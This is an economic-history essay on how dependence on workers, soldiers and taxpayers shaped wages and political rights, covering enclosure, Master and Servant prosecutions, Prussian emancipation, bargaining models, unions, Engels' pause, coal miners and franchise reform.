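| Non-working | Nobody | Small children, students, people living on rents, the unemployed |
| Reciprocal | Their household or community | Farmers who eat most of what they grow, people who cook and raise children at home |
| Tributary | A state, or a feudal or religious authority | Conscripts, convicts, serfs on state land |
| Commodified | The market | Self-employed craftsmen, employers, wage workers, plantation slaves |

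Slaves who grow sugar for export are in the same main category as wage workers, because in both cases somebody sells the work or its product. Work can therefore serve a market whether or not the worker is free.

The scheme also allows a person to have more than one kind of work. If a serf works for wages during part of the year, researchers record the activity that takes the most hours as the main one. According to Hofmeester and colleagues, most changes in labour relations are changes in such combinations, especially in the short run. Many families probably came to depend on wages through such changes. A cottager who worked for wages on a neighbour's harvest for three weeks a year might have a grandson who did wage work for three months and a great-grandson who did little other work.

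The categories cannot show who exploited whom. A tenant who sells grain counts as self-employed, even if half the money goes to a landlord.

### Whether enclosure created workers without land

England had an unusually large class of rural wage workers by the eighteenth century, and historians have argued for more than a century about its origins. In many villages, families had once farmed scattered strips in large open fields. Many also had rights to graze animals or gather fuel on common land. Enclosure ended these shared rights and turned the land into compact private holdings. Landowners enclosed land by agreement, by pressure and, from about 1750, mostly through acts of Parliament, which eventually covered about a fifth of England.

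Marx regarded enclosure as theft that forced country people to look for waged work. In *The Village Labourer* (1911), J. L. and Barbara Hammond made a similar case about the parliamentary enclosures. Some supporters of enclosure wanted it to push people into waged work. John Billingsley, who reported on farming in Somerset in the 1790s, complained that a labourer with a cow, a hog and a few geese picked up habits of idleness. The economic historian Jane Humphries later estimated that a cow could bring in as much as half a labourer's wage, and showed that much of what families got from the commons came from the work of women and children.

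J. D. Chambers challenged this account in 1953. He found that population in Nottinghamshire grew in both enclosed and unenclosed villages, and argued that enclosure often created work because it required people to plant hedges, dig ditches and farm the land more intensively. In his view, the new workers came mainly from population growth. England had nearly three times as many people in 1851 as in 1751, but the number of farms they could inherit had not grown as much. The sociologist Charles Tilly similarly thought that the wage-earning class across Europe had grown mostly because wage earners had children, and less because peasants lost their land.

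The timing also makes it less likely that parliamentary enclosure played the main role. In Gregory King's table for 1688, labourers, cottagers and paupers already made up more than half of all families. King may have counted too many of them, but Leigh Shaw-Taylor's research on villages in southern and eastern England also suggests that most labourers there had no cow on the common before Parliament enclosed it. Earlier enclosures, and the merging of small farms into larger ones, may have done more to create a landless class.

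Chambers' evidence is also limited, because people could stay in their village after enclosure and still become poorer or less independent. J. M. Neeson found that common rights were still widespread in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire, and that many small owners and tenants disappeared at enclosure. In a more recent study of English parishes, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found that parliamentary enclosure raised crop yields but also made landholding more unequal.

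Population growth explains why there were more people than farms, but not why the extra people had no claim to land. China's population also grew very fast in the eighteenth century, but sons there usually divided the family's land, and most rural families remained smallholders or tenants. In England, a large farm more often passed intact to one heir. Population growth probably supplied most of England's new wage workers, while enclosure and inheritance took away the access to land that might have let some of them refuse wage work.

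### Jail for leaving a job

Marx wrote that worker and employer meet in the market as equals before the law, though elsewhere in *Capital* he complained that British law treated them differently in practice. An employer who broke a labour contract faced a civil claim for damages or unpaid wages, but until 1875 a worker who broke one could go to jail.

The rule descended from the Statute of Labourers and a sixteenth-century law on artificers, which applied most clearly to farm work. Naidu and Yuchtman explain in *Web Appendix to “Coercive Contract Enforcement”* that as industry grew, Parliament passed a series of acts extending the rule to new trades. Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, a magistrate could impose up to three months of hard labour on a worker who left before the contract ended. By the 1860s there were roughly 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales.

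Suppose a miner agrees to work for a year at 20 shillings a week. The price of coal then jumps, and a neighbouring pit offers 25. If his employer can only sue him, the threat is weak because the miner has little money to pay damages, so the employer must match the offer or lose him. If the employer can have him jailed, the miner will probably stay for 20 shillings.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, tested whether employers used the law in this way. They compared counties that specialised in different industries, and measured employers' need for workers by changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal. A rise in the price of iron, for example, should matter much more in a county full of ironworks than in one full of cotton mills. They found that prosecutions increased when a county's main industry was booming. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties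 in 1875, wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been more common, and responded more strongly to the demand for labour.

They also suggest that workers got something in return, because an employer who knows that his workers cannot leave in a good year can afford to promise them steady pay in a bad one. But the same law bound both workers who wanted this bargain and workers who wanted to be free to leave, so its existence does not show that most of them would have chosen the bargain.

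The finding about prosecutions is not very secure. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original results in *Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”*, but the results held up in only half of their additional checks. The results changed when these prosecutions were compared with those for other offences, and when the analysis allowed for different year-to-year changes in each region. Some of the apparent effect may therefore reflect busier courts or regional booms.

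There is also evidence, independent of these statistics, that employers relied on the law. Steinberg's *England's Great Transformation* uses three local case studies to argue that employers and courts worked together to control industrial workers. Workers also thought the law mattered. Frank describes a long campaign against it by trade unions, a few radical solicitors and the Chartists, a mass movement for political reform. Britain was not unusual. According to Stanziani's *The Persistent Servant*, Europeans regarded even free labour under contract as the employer's property until the end of the nineteenth century.

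### Free and unfree labour as a range

The legal historian Robert Steinfeld concluded from this history that free and unfree labour are not two separate kinds of work. In *Coercion, Contract, and Free Labor in the Nineteenth Century* (2001), he argues that nearly all workers choose between unpleasant alternatives, and that the law determines how unpleasant these are through punishments for quitting and rules about vagrancy, poor relief and who may use land.

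American courts in the early nineteenth century mostly refused to jail adults for leaving a job. But in *Stark v. Parker* (1824), a Massachusetts court ruled that a farmhand who left before finishing a year's contract could not claim any pay for the months he had worked. A man with nine months' wages at stake might find it harder to leave than one who risked two weeks in jail, although the usual view counts only the second man as unfree.

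Slavery and wage labour can be very far apart on Steinfeld's range, so his argument doesn't imply that slavery was just a bad job. A slaveholder could sell a woman's children, and no wage contract allowed that. The freed people in the American South who turned down high pay for gang work clearly thought the difference was enormous. Steinfeld's argument is more useful for the arrangements in between, such as debt bondage, indentured labour and visas that tie migrants to one employer.

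A government that emancipates people can free them from one kind of pressure while leaving others in place or adding new ones.

### Why some elites gave up coercion

Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806 and took about half its territory, and reforming officials used the crisis to remove some of the lords' power over serfs. An edict of 1807 gave everyone personal freedom from 1810. Most peasants still owed work to their lords, however, and under a law of 1821 they could end this duty only by paying 25 times its yearly value in money or land. Lords and peasants negotiated the terms, and the process took decades.

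In *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (2024), Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues argue that lords who owned industrial equipment had a reason to speed up the emancipation of labour. Force suits simple tasks, as in Bohemia, better than work that needs care, such as tending machinery. On an estate with an ironworks at Wocklum in Westphalia, serfs carted wood and ore, while skilled charcoal burners earned high wages.

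Their model expresses output as

Y = A H^(1−α) K^α

where K is equipment, H is labour adjusted for care and skill, A is the level of technology, and α is the share of output that goes to equipment owners when workers are free. With serfs, the lord keeps everything except the serfs' subsistence, but they make no extra effort. With free workers he keeps only the share α, but they have a reason to work well, and better equipment makes good work worth more.

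Suppose, for example, that α is one half, A is 4, subsistence is 1 and extra effort brings diminishing returns. With 8 units of equipment per worker, freedom raises output per worker from about 11 to 16, but the lord's income falls from 10 to 8, so he keeps his serfs. With 125 units, freedom raises output from about 45 to 100 and the lord's income from 44 to 50, so he gains by freeing them even if they pay him nothing for their freedom.

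To test this, Ashraf and colleagues compared 261 Prussian counties, using the number of water mills per person in 1819 as a measure of equipment, because nobles owned nearly all the mills. In counties with one standard deviation more mills per person, the rate at which serfs gained their freedom between 1821 and 1848 was about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation higher. The effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only counties in the same province. The researchers reply that this comparison discards much of the useful variation in an already rough measure. They also found that lords in counties with more mills settled for lower payments, and this result held even within provinces. If serfs in those counties had only been more eager to leave, lords could have charged more.

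The researchers also compared their explanation with others. Mills accounted for about 11% of the variation between counties that all their measures together explained. Towns, where workers might find other jobs, accounted for about 10%, and population density for 4%. Local uprisings, estates bought by commoners and French occupation each accounted for less than 1%.

Revolt and war may still have been important. These figures compare counties, so they can detect only causes that differed between counties. The defeat of 1806 affected the whole kingdom, and without it there might have been no new law for lords to apply, quickly or slowly. Fear of revolution could likewise have moved the government in Berlin without visibly affecting which counties freed their serfs sooner.

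Russia's government also acted after a military defeat, in the Crimean War. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told nobles in Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below, which suggests that he feared revolt as well. Many landowners opposed the reform he carried out in 1861. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017) find that the reform greatly increased farm output, industrial development and peasants' living standards. They estimate that Russia would have been about 50% richer by 1913 if the serfs had been freed in 1820. Landowners had not given up serfdom voluntarily, despite the size of the gain to the country.

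Moral campaigns are the hardest cause to measure, but Britain provides good evidence that they mattered. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Parliament turned against slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Hundreds of thousands of people who owned no slaves signed petitions against slavery. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the Atlantic trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for about sixty years. Still, Parliament passed the 1833 act ending colonial slavery less than two years after a huge slave revolt in Jamaica, and it paid the owners £20 million in compensation. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people ended slavery themselves through a revolt that began in 1791.

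Self-interest therefore works best as an explanation of how quickly some owners freed people once the law allowed it. When a whole system ended, governments, campaigners or the enslaved themselves had usually forced owners to give it up.

Even the Prussian lords who gained from emancipation kept much of their control over the peasants. Many peasants had to hand over between a third and two-thirds of their land to get a secure title to the rest, which often left them with too little to live on. They also had to pay a large fee to move permanently to another municipality, which until 1842 could refuse to admit them. Many therefore went on working for the same lords, now for wages.

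By Marx's definition, the lords were still exploiting these families after serfdom ended, and exploitation could also outlast wage labour. People who stop selling their labour power might live on their own land, work under a state's orders, serve in a rich household or find that nobody wants their work. Only some of these outcomes would involve exploitation.

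## What gives workers power to bargain over wages

Once Prussian peasants were free, they could in principle refuse the wage that a former lord offered and hold out for more. How much they gained by this depended on what else they could live on and how badly the lord wanted them. Economists often describe such a bargain with the formula

w = b + β(c − b)

where w is the wage and b is the worker's outside option. The employer would pay at most c before turning to a substitute, such as another worker or a machine. The two sides together gain c − b by reaching an agreement, and β is the worker's share of that gain.

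Suppose the lowest wage a worker will accept (b) is 40, the employer's cost of getting the job done without that worker (c) is 100, and the worker's share of the gain from a deal (β) is 0.5. The gain is c minus b, or 60, and the worker gets half of it on top of 40, for a wage of 70. If a new machine can do the job for 50, c falls to 50 and the wage falls to 45, even though the worker is as good at the job as before. If the machine's cost drops below 40, the employer will not pay any wage the worker would accept.

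β covers everything else that affects the split, such as which side can afford to wait longer. Economists can rarely measure it directly. They usually work it out from the wage, so the formula cannot explain by itself why one group of workers got a better deal than another. It does show how a cheap substitute limits what hard bargaining can achieve. If a union raises β from 0.5 to 0.9, the wage goes up by 24 when c is 100, but by only 4 when c is 50.

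### Scarce skills, bottlenecks and unions

Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they get by organising in unions or parties. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they have scarce skills that employers need, when unemployment is low, or when they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when a few of them can halt a much larger operation by stopping work.

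British handloom weavers had marketplace power for about a generation. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 with the machines of about 1795. Yarn became so plentiful that employers needed many more weavers to turn it into cloth. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites figures showing that weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830.

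Handloom weavers probably lost much of their bargaining power before power looms arrived in large numbers. Their real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 people still wove by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, and good pay had attracted thousands of newcomers, so an employer could replace one weaver with another. Acemoglu and Johnson instead blame the power loom for the collapse in weavers' pay.

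Car workers in Flint, Michigan, had workplace power. At the end of 1936, a small minority of General Motors' workers occupied Flint plants that made parts for much of the company. General Motors' output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February, and the company soon recognised their union. The strikers also needed some political luck, which they got when Michigan's governor declined to use the National Guard to remove them. Silver contrasts them with textile workers, who struck often but won less because stopping one mill did not stop the others.

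Organisation can also increase what an employer stands to lose. In the imaginary workshop with ten weavers, the owner would lose 66 rolls of cloth a year if one weaver left, but 900 if they all did, which is 90 per weaver. If each weaver's outside option is worth 40 rolls and β is 0.5, a weaver who bargains alone gets 53 rolls, while weavers who bargain together get 65 each. This works only if the owner cannot replace all ten, which is one reason unions have fought so hard against strikebreakers.

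### Employers who set wages

Many workers never negotiate their wage. They take what the employer offers or look elsewhere. If few of them would leave for slightly better pay, the employer can keep the wage below their marginal product. Economists call this power monopsony. The word means a single buyer, but an employer can have monopsony power even in a city with many employers if workers find it hard to learn about other jobs or travel to them.

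The size of the gap depends on ε, the percentage by which a firm's workforce would grow if it raised pay by 1%. Since the firm must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, that worker costs it w(1 + 1/ε). It stops hiring when this equals the marginal product, m. The wage is then

w = mε/(1 + ε)

If ε is 4, workers get 80% of their marginal product. The easier it is for them to move, the higher ε is and the closer they get to 100%.

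A union or a minimum wage that raises pay from 80% to 90% of marginal product may increase employment, because a monopsonist can no longer lower wages by hiring fewer workers. In the bargaining formula, by contrast, a higher wage only moves money from the employer to the worker, unless the wage exceeds c.

Under monopsony, employers can need workers badly without paying them well. The only hospital in a town may be severely short of nurses and still refuse to raise the starting wage.

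### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists who grew rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period after him in *Engels' pause* (2009). By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He estimated that the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, and recovered by 1900.

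Allen explains the timing of wage growth by the supply of capital, and bargaining plays no part in his explanation. He argues that new technology greatly increased the demand for capital, which included housing for the growing cities as well as machines. Capital and labour could not easily replace each other, so output could grow quickly only if capital did too. Workers saved almost nothing and capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so profits had to rise before the supply of capital could meet this demand. It did so by mid-century, and wages began to rise with output.

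When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages lagged very little. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, also attribute wage stagnation to rapid population growth. In Silver's terms, British workers had little marketplace power because there were so many of them relative to the available capital.

Crafts disputes the numbers. Using newer estimates of national output, he found that output per worker rose by 43.9% between 1770 and 1840 and real wages by 27.1%, while the labour share hardly changed. Real wages could lag behind output without lowering the labour share because workers did not buy the same things that Britain produced. They spent much of their pay on food and rent, while the country produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 39.8%, almost as much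 as output per worker. In Crafts' figures, profits gained mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

Crafts also collected earlier estimates of the labour share, including those of the economic historian Gregory Clark.

| Estimate | About 1770 | About 1800 | About 1840 | About 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Allen, 2019 | 59.1% (1759) | 56.6% (1798) | 56.6% (1846) | 55.1% (1867) |
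| Clark, 2010 | 58.4% | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| Crafts, 2020 | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

Only Allen's 2009 figures contain a large fall. His own later figures, which he built from social tables, do not.

Estimates of living standards differ as well. *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998) allows for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life, and finds that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) studies workers hired by the year, and concludes that estimates based on day wages understate workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Its income series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. Workers' living standards probably improved slowly for decades, but the evidence that capital gained at labour's expense is much weaker.

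Acemoglu and Johnson think that workers' lack of political power also held wages down. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law banned collective bargaining for much of the period. The timing only partly supports this, because wages began to catch up in the 1840s, about thirty years before unions had a secure legal position. But by Allen's figures, real wages grew 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900, while output per worker grew 1.03%, so the growth of unions may have helped later.

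### American unions

Better evidence about unions comes from the United States, where pollsters were already asking about membership in the 1930s. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) combines more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, covering about 980,000 households, with later government data. Union households had incomes 10% to 20% higher than those of similar households without a union member, and this premium changed little over the period. From the 1940s to the 1960s, union households were less educated than others and more often non-white, so the premium went largely to people who would otherwise have earned less.

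Farber and colleagues used several methods to estimate how much unions contributed to the fall in income inequality up to 1968 and its rise afterwards.

| Method | Part of the fall in the Gini, 1936–68 | Part of the rise in the Gini, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating union households' incomes as if they had no union | 24% | 10% |
| Comparing years across the whole country | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |

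The recalculation leaves out any effect on other workers, whose employers may raise pay to keep unions away. The comparison of years can include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, and Farber and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound.

Farber and colleagues also studied how unions had grown. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise, and during the Second World War the federal government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. Union membership grew faster and inequality fell further in states where these policies had more effect. They estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in the proportion of households with a union member increased a state's labour share by 3.3 points. During the Korean War, defence orders went mostly to the same states but without pro-union conditions, and neither membership nor inequality responded. Farber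 and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in applying these results to other periods.

Strikes had also been more common since at least 1914 in the states most affected by the policies, but most of the early strikes failed. Employers there had needed workers before 1935 too. The main difference afterwards was that the federal government had taken the workers' side.

### Explanations for the falling labour share

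Union membership in the American private sector has fallen from over a third of workers in the 1950s to about 6%. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that workers' loss of power is the main reason the labour share has fallen since the early 1980s. In their view, workers used to get part of their firms' rents, meaning profits above what competition would allow. Large firms, for example, have long paid more than small ones for similar workers, but this premium has shrunk by about a third since the 1980s.

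Stansbury and Summers compare this explanation with the alternatives. They argue that if technology or foreign competition had simply made labour less valuable, the large rise in profits and company valuations would be hard to explain. Greater monopoly or monopsony power could explain the profits, but is harder to reconcile with low unemployment and low inflation. A loss of worker power could explain all of these trends, because employers who face less pressure for higher pay can hire more people without setting off inflation. Unions also declined about as fast in industries without foreign competition as in those with it, and the decline was much steeper in the United States than in many countries with access to the same technology.

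A study by the economist David Autor and colleagues, published the same year, fits this account less well. They found that the labour share fell mainly because sales moved to very productive "superstar" firms that spend little of their revenue on wages. The typical firm's labour share changed much less, which would be surprising if workers everywhere had lost power.

The explanations also overlap. A cheaper machine or foreign supplier lowers c, which weakens workers even if the law and their union stay the same. Stansbury and Summers accept that this happened but think changes in policy and in how firms are run mattered more.

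Market concentration and the labour share may have been connected long before the 1980s. *Labour market concentration since the British industrial revolution* (Kushnarev, 2026) finds that between 1851 and 1881, employment in local British industries became more concentrated in a few firms when the labour share fell, and less concentrated when it rose. Thirty years of data is too little to show which caused the other.

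The labour share in the United States has kept falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. The worldwide decline has been much smaller, from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024, according to the ILO.

Over longer periods the labour share has sometimes risen substantially. Kushnarev estimates that in Britain it grew by more than 25 percentage points between 1750 and 2016, to about 75%. This implies a share of about 50% in 1750, which is lower than any of the eighteenth-century estimates in the table above, so the true rise may be smaller. Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that the recent global fall is within the range of past fluctuations, which makes its size less alarming but does not show that it will reverse.

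### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers unusual power. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal, which reached factories and cities through a small number of mines, railway lines and docks. Miners worked underground in small groups with little supervision, which helped them organise. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries. Together with railwaymen and dockers, miners could cut off a country's energy, and Mitchell thinks this threat helped win voting rights and welfare programmes.

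Mitchell argues that oil workers had less power than coal workers. Producing oil takes fewer people, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did for coal, and a tanker can sail to another port if dockers strike. He also claims that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its coal miners.

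The Iranian oil workers' strikes of late 1978 are a counterexample. They cut the country's exports from about 5 million barrels a day to nothing, which helped bring down the shah. The historian Peyman Jafari, who has studied the strikes, argues that Mitchell gives too much weight to the physical properties of oil and too little to how workers organised. Mitchell could reply that the strikes hurt the Iranian government more than the countries that bought its oil, because other producers made up much of the lost supply.

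Coal did not always give miners power. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2021) describes the huge colliery at Fushun in Manchuria, where Japanese and then Chinese governments depended on coal but gave miners little say.

The same kind of strike could have opposite results even in one country. In 1972 British miners stopped coal from reaching power stations, caused blackouts and won a large pay rise within seven weeks. Their 1984 strike lasted a year and failed. This time the government had built up large stocks of coal, power stations burned much more oil, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Mitchell seems right that cheap oil weakened miners, but in 1984 their own divisions and the government's preparations also weakened them.

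### Needed but weak

Peasants fed everyone in agrarian societies but were often among the weakest people in them. They were scattered, and they could rarely risk stopping work because a family that refused to plant would usually go hungry before its lord did. Rulers could also take the harvest by force. In 1932 and 1933, the Soviet government relied on peasants' grain to feed its cities and pay for imported machinery. Many peasants resisted, but officials seized grain even from starving villages, and millions of people died.

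To have power over their pay, workers must therefore be needed and also be able to survive refusing to work. Many English labourers could refuse work after the Black Death because other employers were eager to hire them. Being needed matters because a strike by people whose work nobody wants does an employer no harm.

People without work can have other kinds of power. In Argentina in the late 1990s, unemployed workers had no work to withhold, so they blocked highways instead and won places on public work schemes.

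## Whether dependence on workers, soldiers and taxpayers produced political rights

The unemployed Argentines' success bears on an older dispute about why ordinary people have votes, schools and welfare. In the fifth century BC, an anonymous Athenian pamphleteer who disliked democracy conceded that the poor had some claim to rule, because they rowed the warships that made Athens powerful. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that citizens have had unusual leverage since industrialisation, when states began relying on huge numbers of them to work, pay taxes and fight.

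The claim that dependence produced political rights has two parts. The first is that elites granted rights because they stood to lose output, soldiers or revenue if people stopped cooperating. The second is that they would have granted fewer rights if they had needed people less. This is harder to test because hardly any elite before the age of oil could do without ordinary people. Elites may also grant rights for reasons unrelated to needing anyone's labour.

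| Reason for giving way | What the elite fears or wants | Does it need ordinary people? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | It fears strikes | Yes, as workers |
| War | It fears desertion or a lack of recruits | Yes, as soldiers |
| Taxes | It fears that people will refuse to pay | Yes, as taxpayers |
| Revolt | It fears losing property, office or life | No |
| Rivalry within the elite | One faction wants an advantage over another | Only as voters or allies |
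| Persuasion | It comes to think reform is right or popular | No |

Several of these reasons can apply at once. A general strike, for example, costs employers money and may also make them fear a revolution.

### The vote as a lasting promise

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave the poor the vote to prevent revolutions, even though a poor majority could use it to tax the rich. On this account, a promise of future redistribution would not have been enough, because the poor would not have believed it.

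Suppose a poor family has an income of 10 a year. If the government taxed the rich as heavily as the economy could bear, the family would have 20. A revolution would destroy a lot of property but leave the family with 17 a year for good. The poor can organise a revolt only in some years. In such a year the elite can offer to pay the higher taxes, but everyone knows it will stop paying once the danger has passed.

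If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the elite's offer is worth as much to the family as a steady income of

20 − 9(1 − q)

where q is the chance that a revolt will be possible in any given year. If q is 10%, the offer is worth only 11.9, and the family would do better to revolt. The vote is worth 20, because a poor majority can keep taxes high even in quiet years. The elite therefore extends the vote. If q is 80%, the offer is worth 18.2, which is enough to prevent a revolt without any change in who governs.

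In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a group that can threaten revolt all the time is less likely to get the vote than one that can do so only occasionally. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got social insurance in the 1880s but no real democracy until 1919. The model assumes that an elite can never take the vote back, but in France a law of 1850 took it from 2.8 million men who had gained it after the revolution of 1848.

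The poor in this model are dangerous because they could seize the property of the rich, and they could do that just as well if they were unemployed. Any revolt in the model also succeeds, so it leaves out the soldiers who might put one down. In practice, soldiers' loyalty matters a great deal. German democracy, for example, came in 1918–19, when army units were in revolt.

Elites often said they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill, told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Sweden's conservatives gave way on suffrage in 1918 during an economic crisis and mass protests, with revolutions under way in Russia and Germany. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that when one European country had a revolution, its neighbours' odds of reforming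 the suffrage were 75% higher. Revolutions abroad can frighten an elite without changing how much it needs its own workers, so they help separate the effect of fear from the effect of dependence. But news of them can also inspire reformers who pose no threat to the elite.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832, few people in England could vote, and some tiny boroughs elected two members of Parliament while Manchester elected none. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, demanded money and smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. They signed their threatening letters "Captain Swing", the name of an imaginary leader.

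In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested whether these riots made voters more willing to accept reform. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on Grey's bill, which his Whig party supported and nearly all Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared election results across constituencies, allowing for each one's earlier support for the Whigs and for reform.

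Each additional riot nearby raised the Whigs' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. In the quarter of constituencies with the most riots, this made the Whig share 5.2 points higher than in the quarter with the fewest. Across England the Whig share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but 5.2 points is only 38% of it. When they instead matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none, the difference was about 14 points. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, so they probably had not simply broken out in places that already favoured the Whigs.

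Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect of the riots using each constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots spread along the roads from there. This distance should have affected how a constituency voted only by changing how many riots it had. The method gave even larger effects. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that these larger estimates are misleading because the effect of the riots varied between places and did not rise steadily with their number. He concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution drove voters.

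The bill had already survived a vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that rural riots did not influence how members voted. Violence in the towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Fear may well have influenced voters who lived near the fires, but it was one of several influences on the politicians in London.

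The rioters were losing work to machines, yet they still seem to have frightened some voters into supporting reform. This fits poorly with the view that political power comes from being needed. But the rioters gained little themselves. The government hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act gave the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

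### Rival elites and organised workers

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that most members of an elite can gain by sharing the vote even when nobody threatens them. Suppose a town has ten voters and £100 to spend, and new sewers would be worth £10 to each voter. Three of the voters are undecided. A politician can offer each of them £33 in jobs and contracts, so the town gets no sewers. If ninety more residents could vote, and thirty of the hundred voters were undecided, the politician could offer each of the thirty only about £3, and sewers would win more votes. The seven original voters who got no favours would therefore be better off if the vote were extended.

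British spending fits this account in some respects. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on the poor fell from a peak of 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the elite extended the vote in 1832 as a promise to redistribute money. That idea fits the later reforms better, since taxes on the rich and spending on the poor did eventually rise. Lizzeri and Persico regard their theory as compatible with some threat of revolt.

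In *Inequality and Democratisation*, Ansell and Samuels argue that the conflict over democratisation is between landowners and newly rich industrialists and professionals. The newly rich wanted protection from a state that could seize or tax their wealth, and that wealth made them harder to ignore. Ansell and Samuels find that democratisation was less likely where landownership was unequal, but more likely where incomes were unequal. They contrast Britain in 1867, with an income Gini of 0.51, with China in 1880, where nearly everyone was poor and the Gini was only 0.24. Their basic model leaves out the masses, so the elite may depend on other people's money but does not need to fear its labourers.

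Parties competed over reform too. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a bill more radical than the Liberal one he had just helped to defeat. Some historians think he was looking for new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because the bill increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson argue instead that both parties saw reform as inevitable after the Hyde Park riots of 1866 and each wanted to set its terms.

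These theories give workers' own organisations little credit, but in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argued that industry led to democracy mainly by creating a working class that could organise. Belgium is perhaps the clearest example of workers getting the vote by withholding their labour. In April 1893 its parliament rejected universal male suffrage, the Workers' Party called a general strike, and within a week parliament had accepted a version that gave extra votes to richer and better-educated men. A larger strike for equal votes failed in 1902. Belgian industry needed its workers as much as before, but the government held firm and the strikers' Liberal allies deserted them. Men got equal votes only after the First World War.

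### Mass armies

War gives elites another reason to bargain with ordinary people. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a common version of this argument, in which guns ended the dominance of armoured horsemen and gave an advantage to states with many willing soldiers. A reader of the essay objected that longbowmen and pikemen were already beating knights in the late Middle Ages without bringing democracy. This fits England, where longbowmen did not get the vote, but fits the Swiss cantons less well, since they had both pikemen and popular assemblies.

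Enormous armies came much later. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land and keep moving to avoid starving. Railways could supply millions of men, and some states came to field a tenth of their population. Onorato and colleagues found that armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after about 1970, when guided missiles allowed precise strikes from far away. They found no significant jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many historians regard as the start of the mass army.

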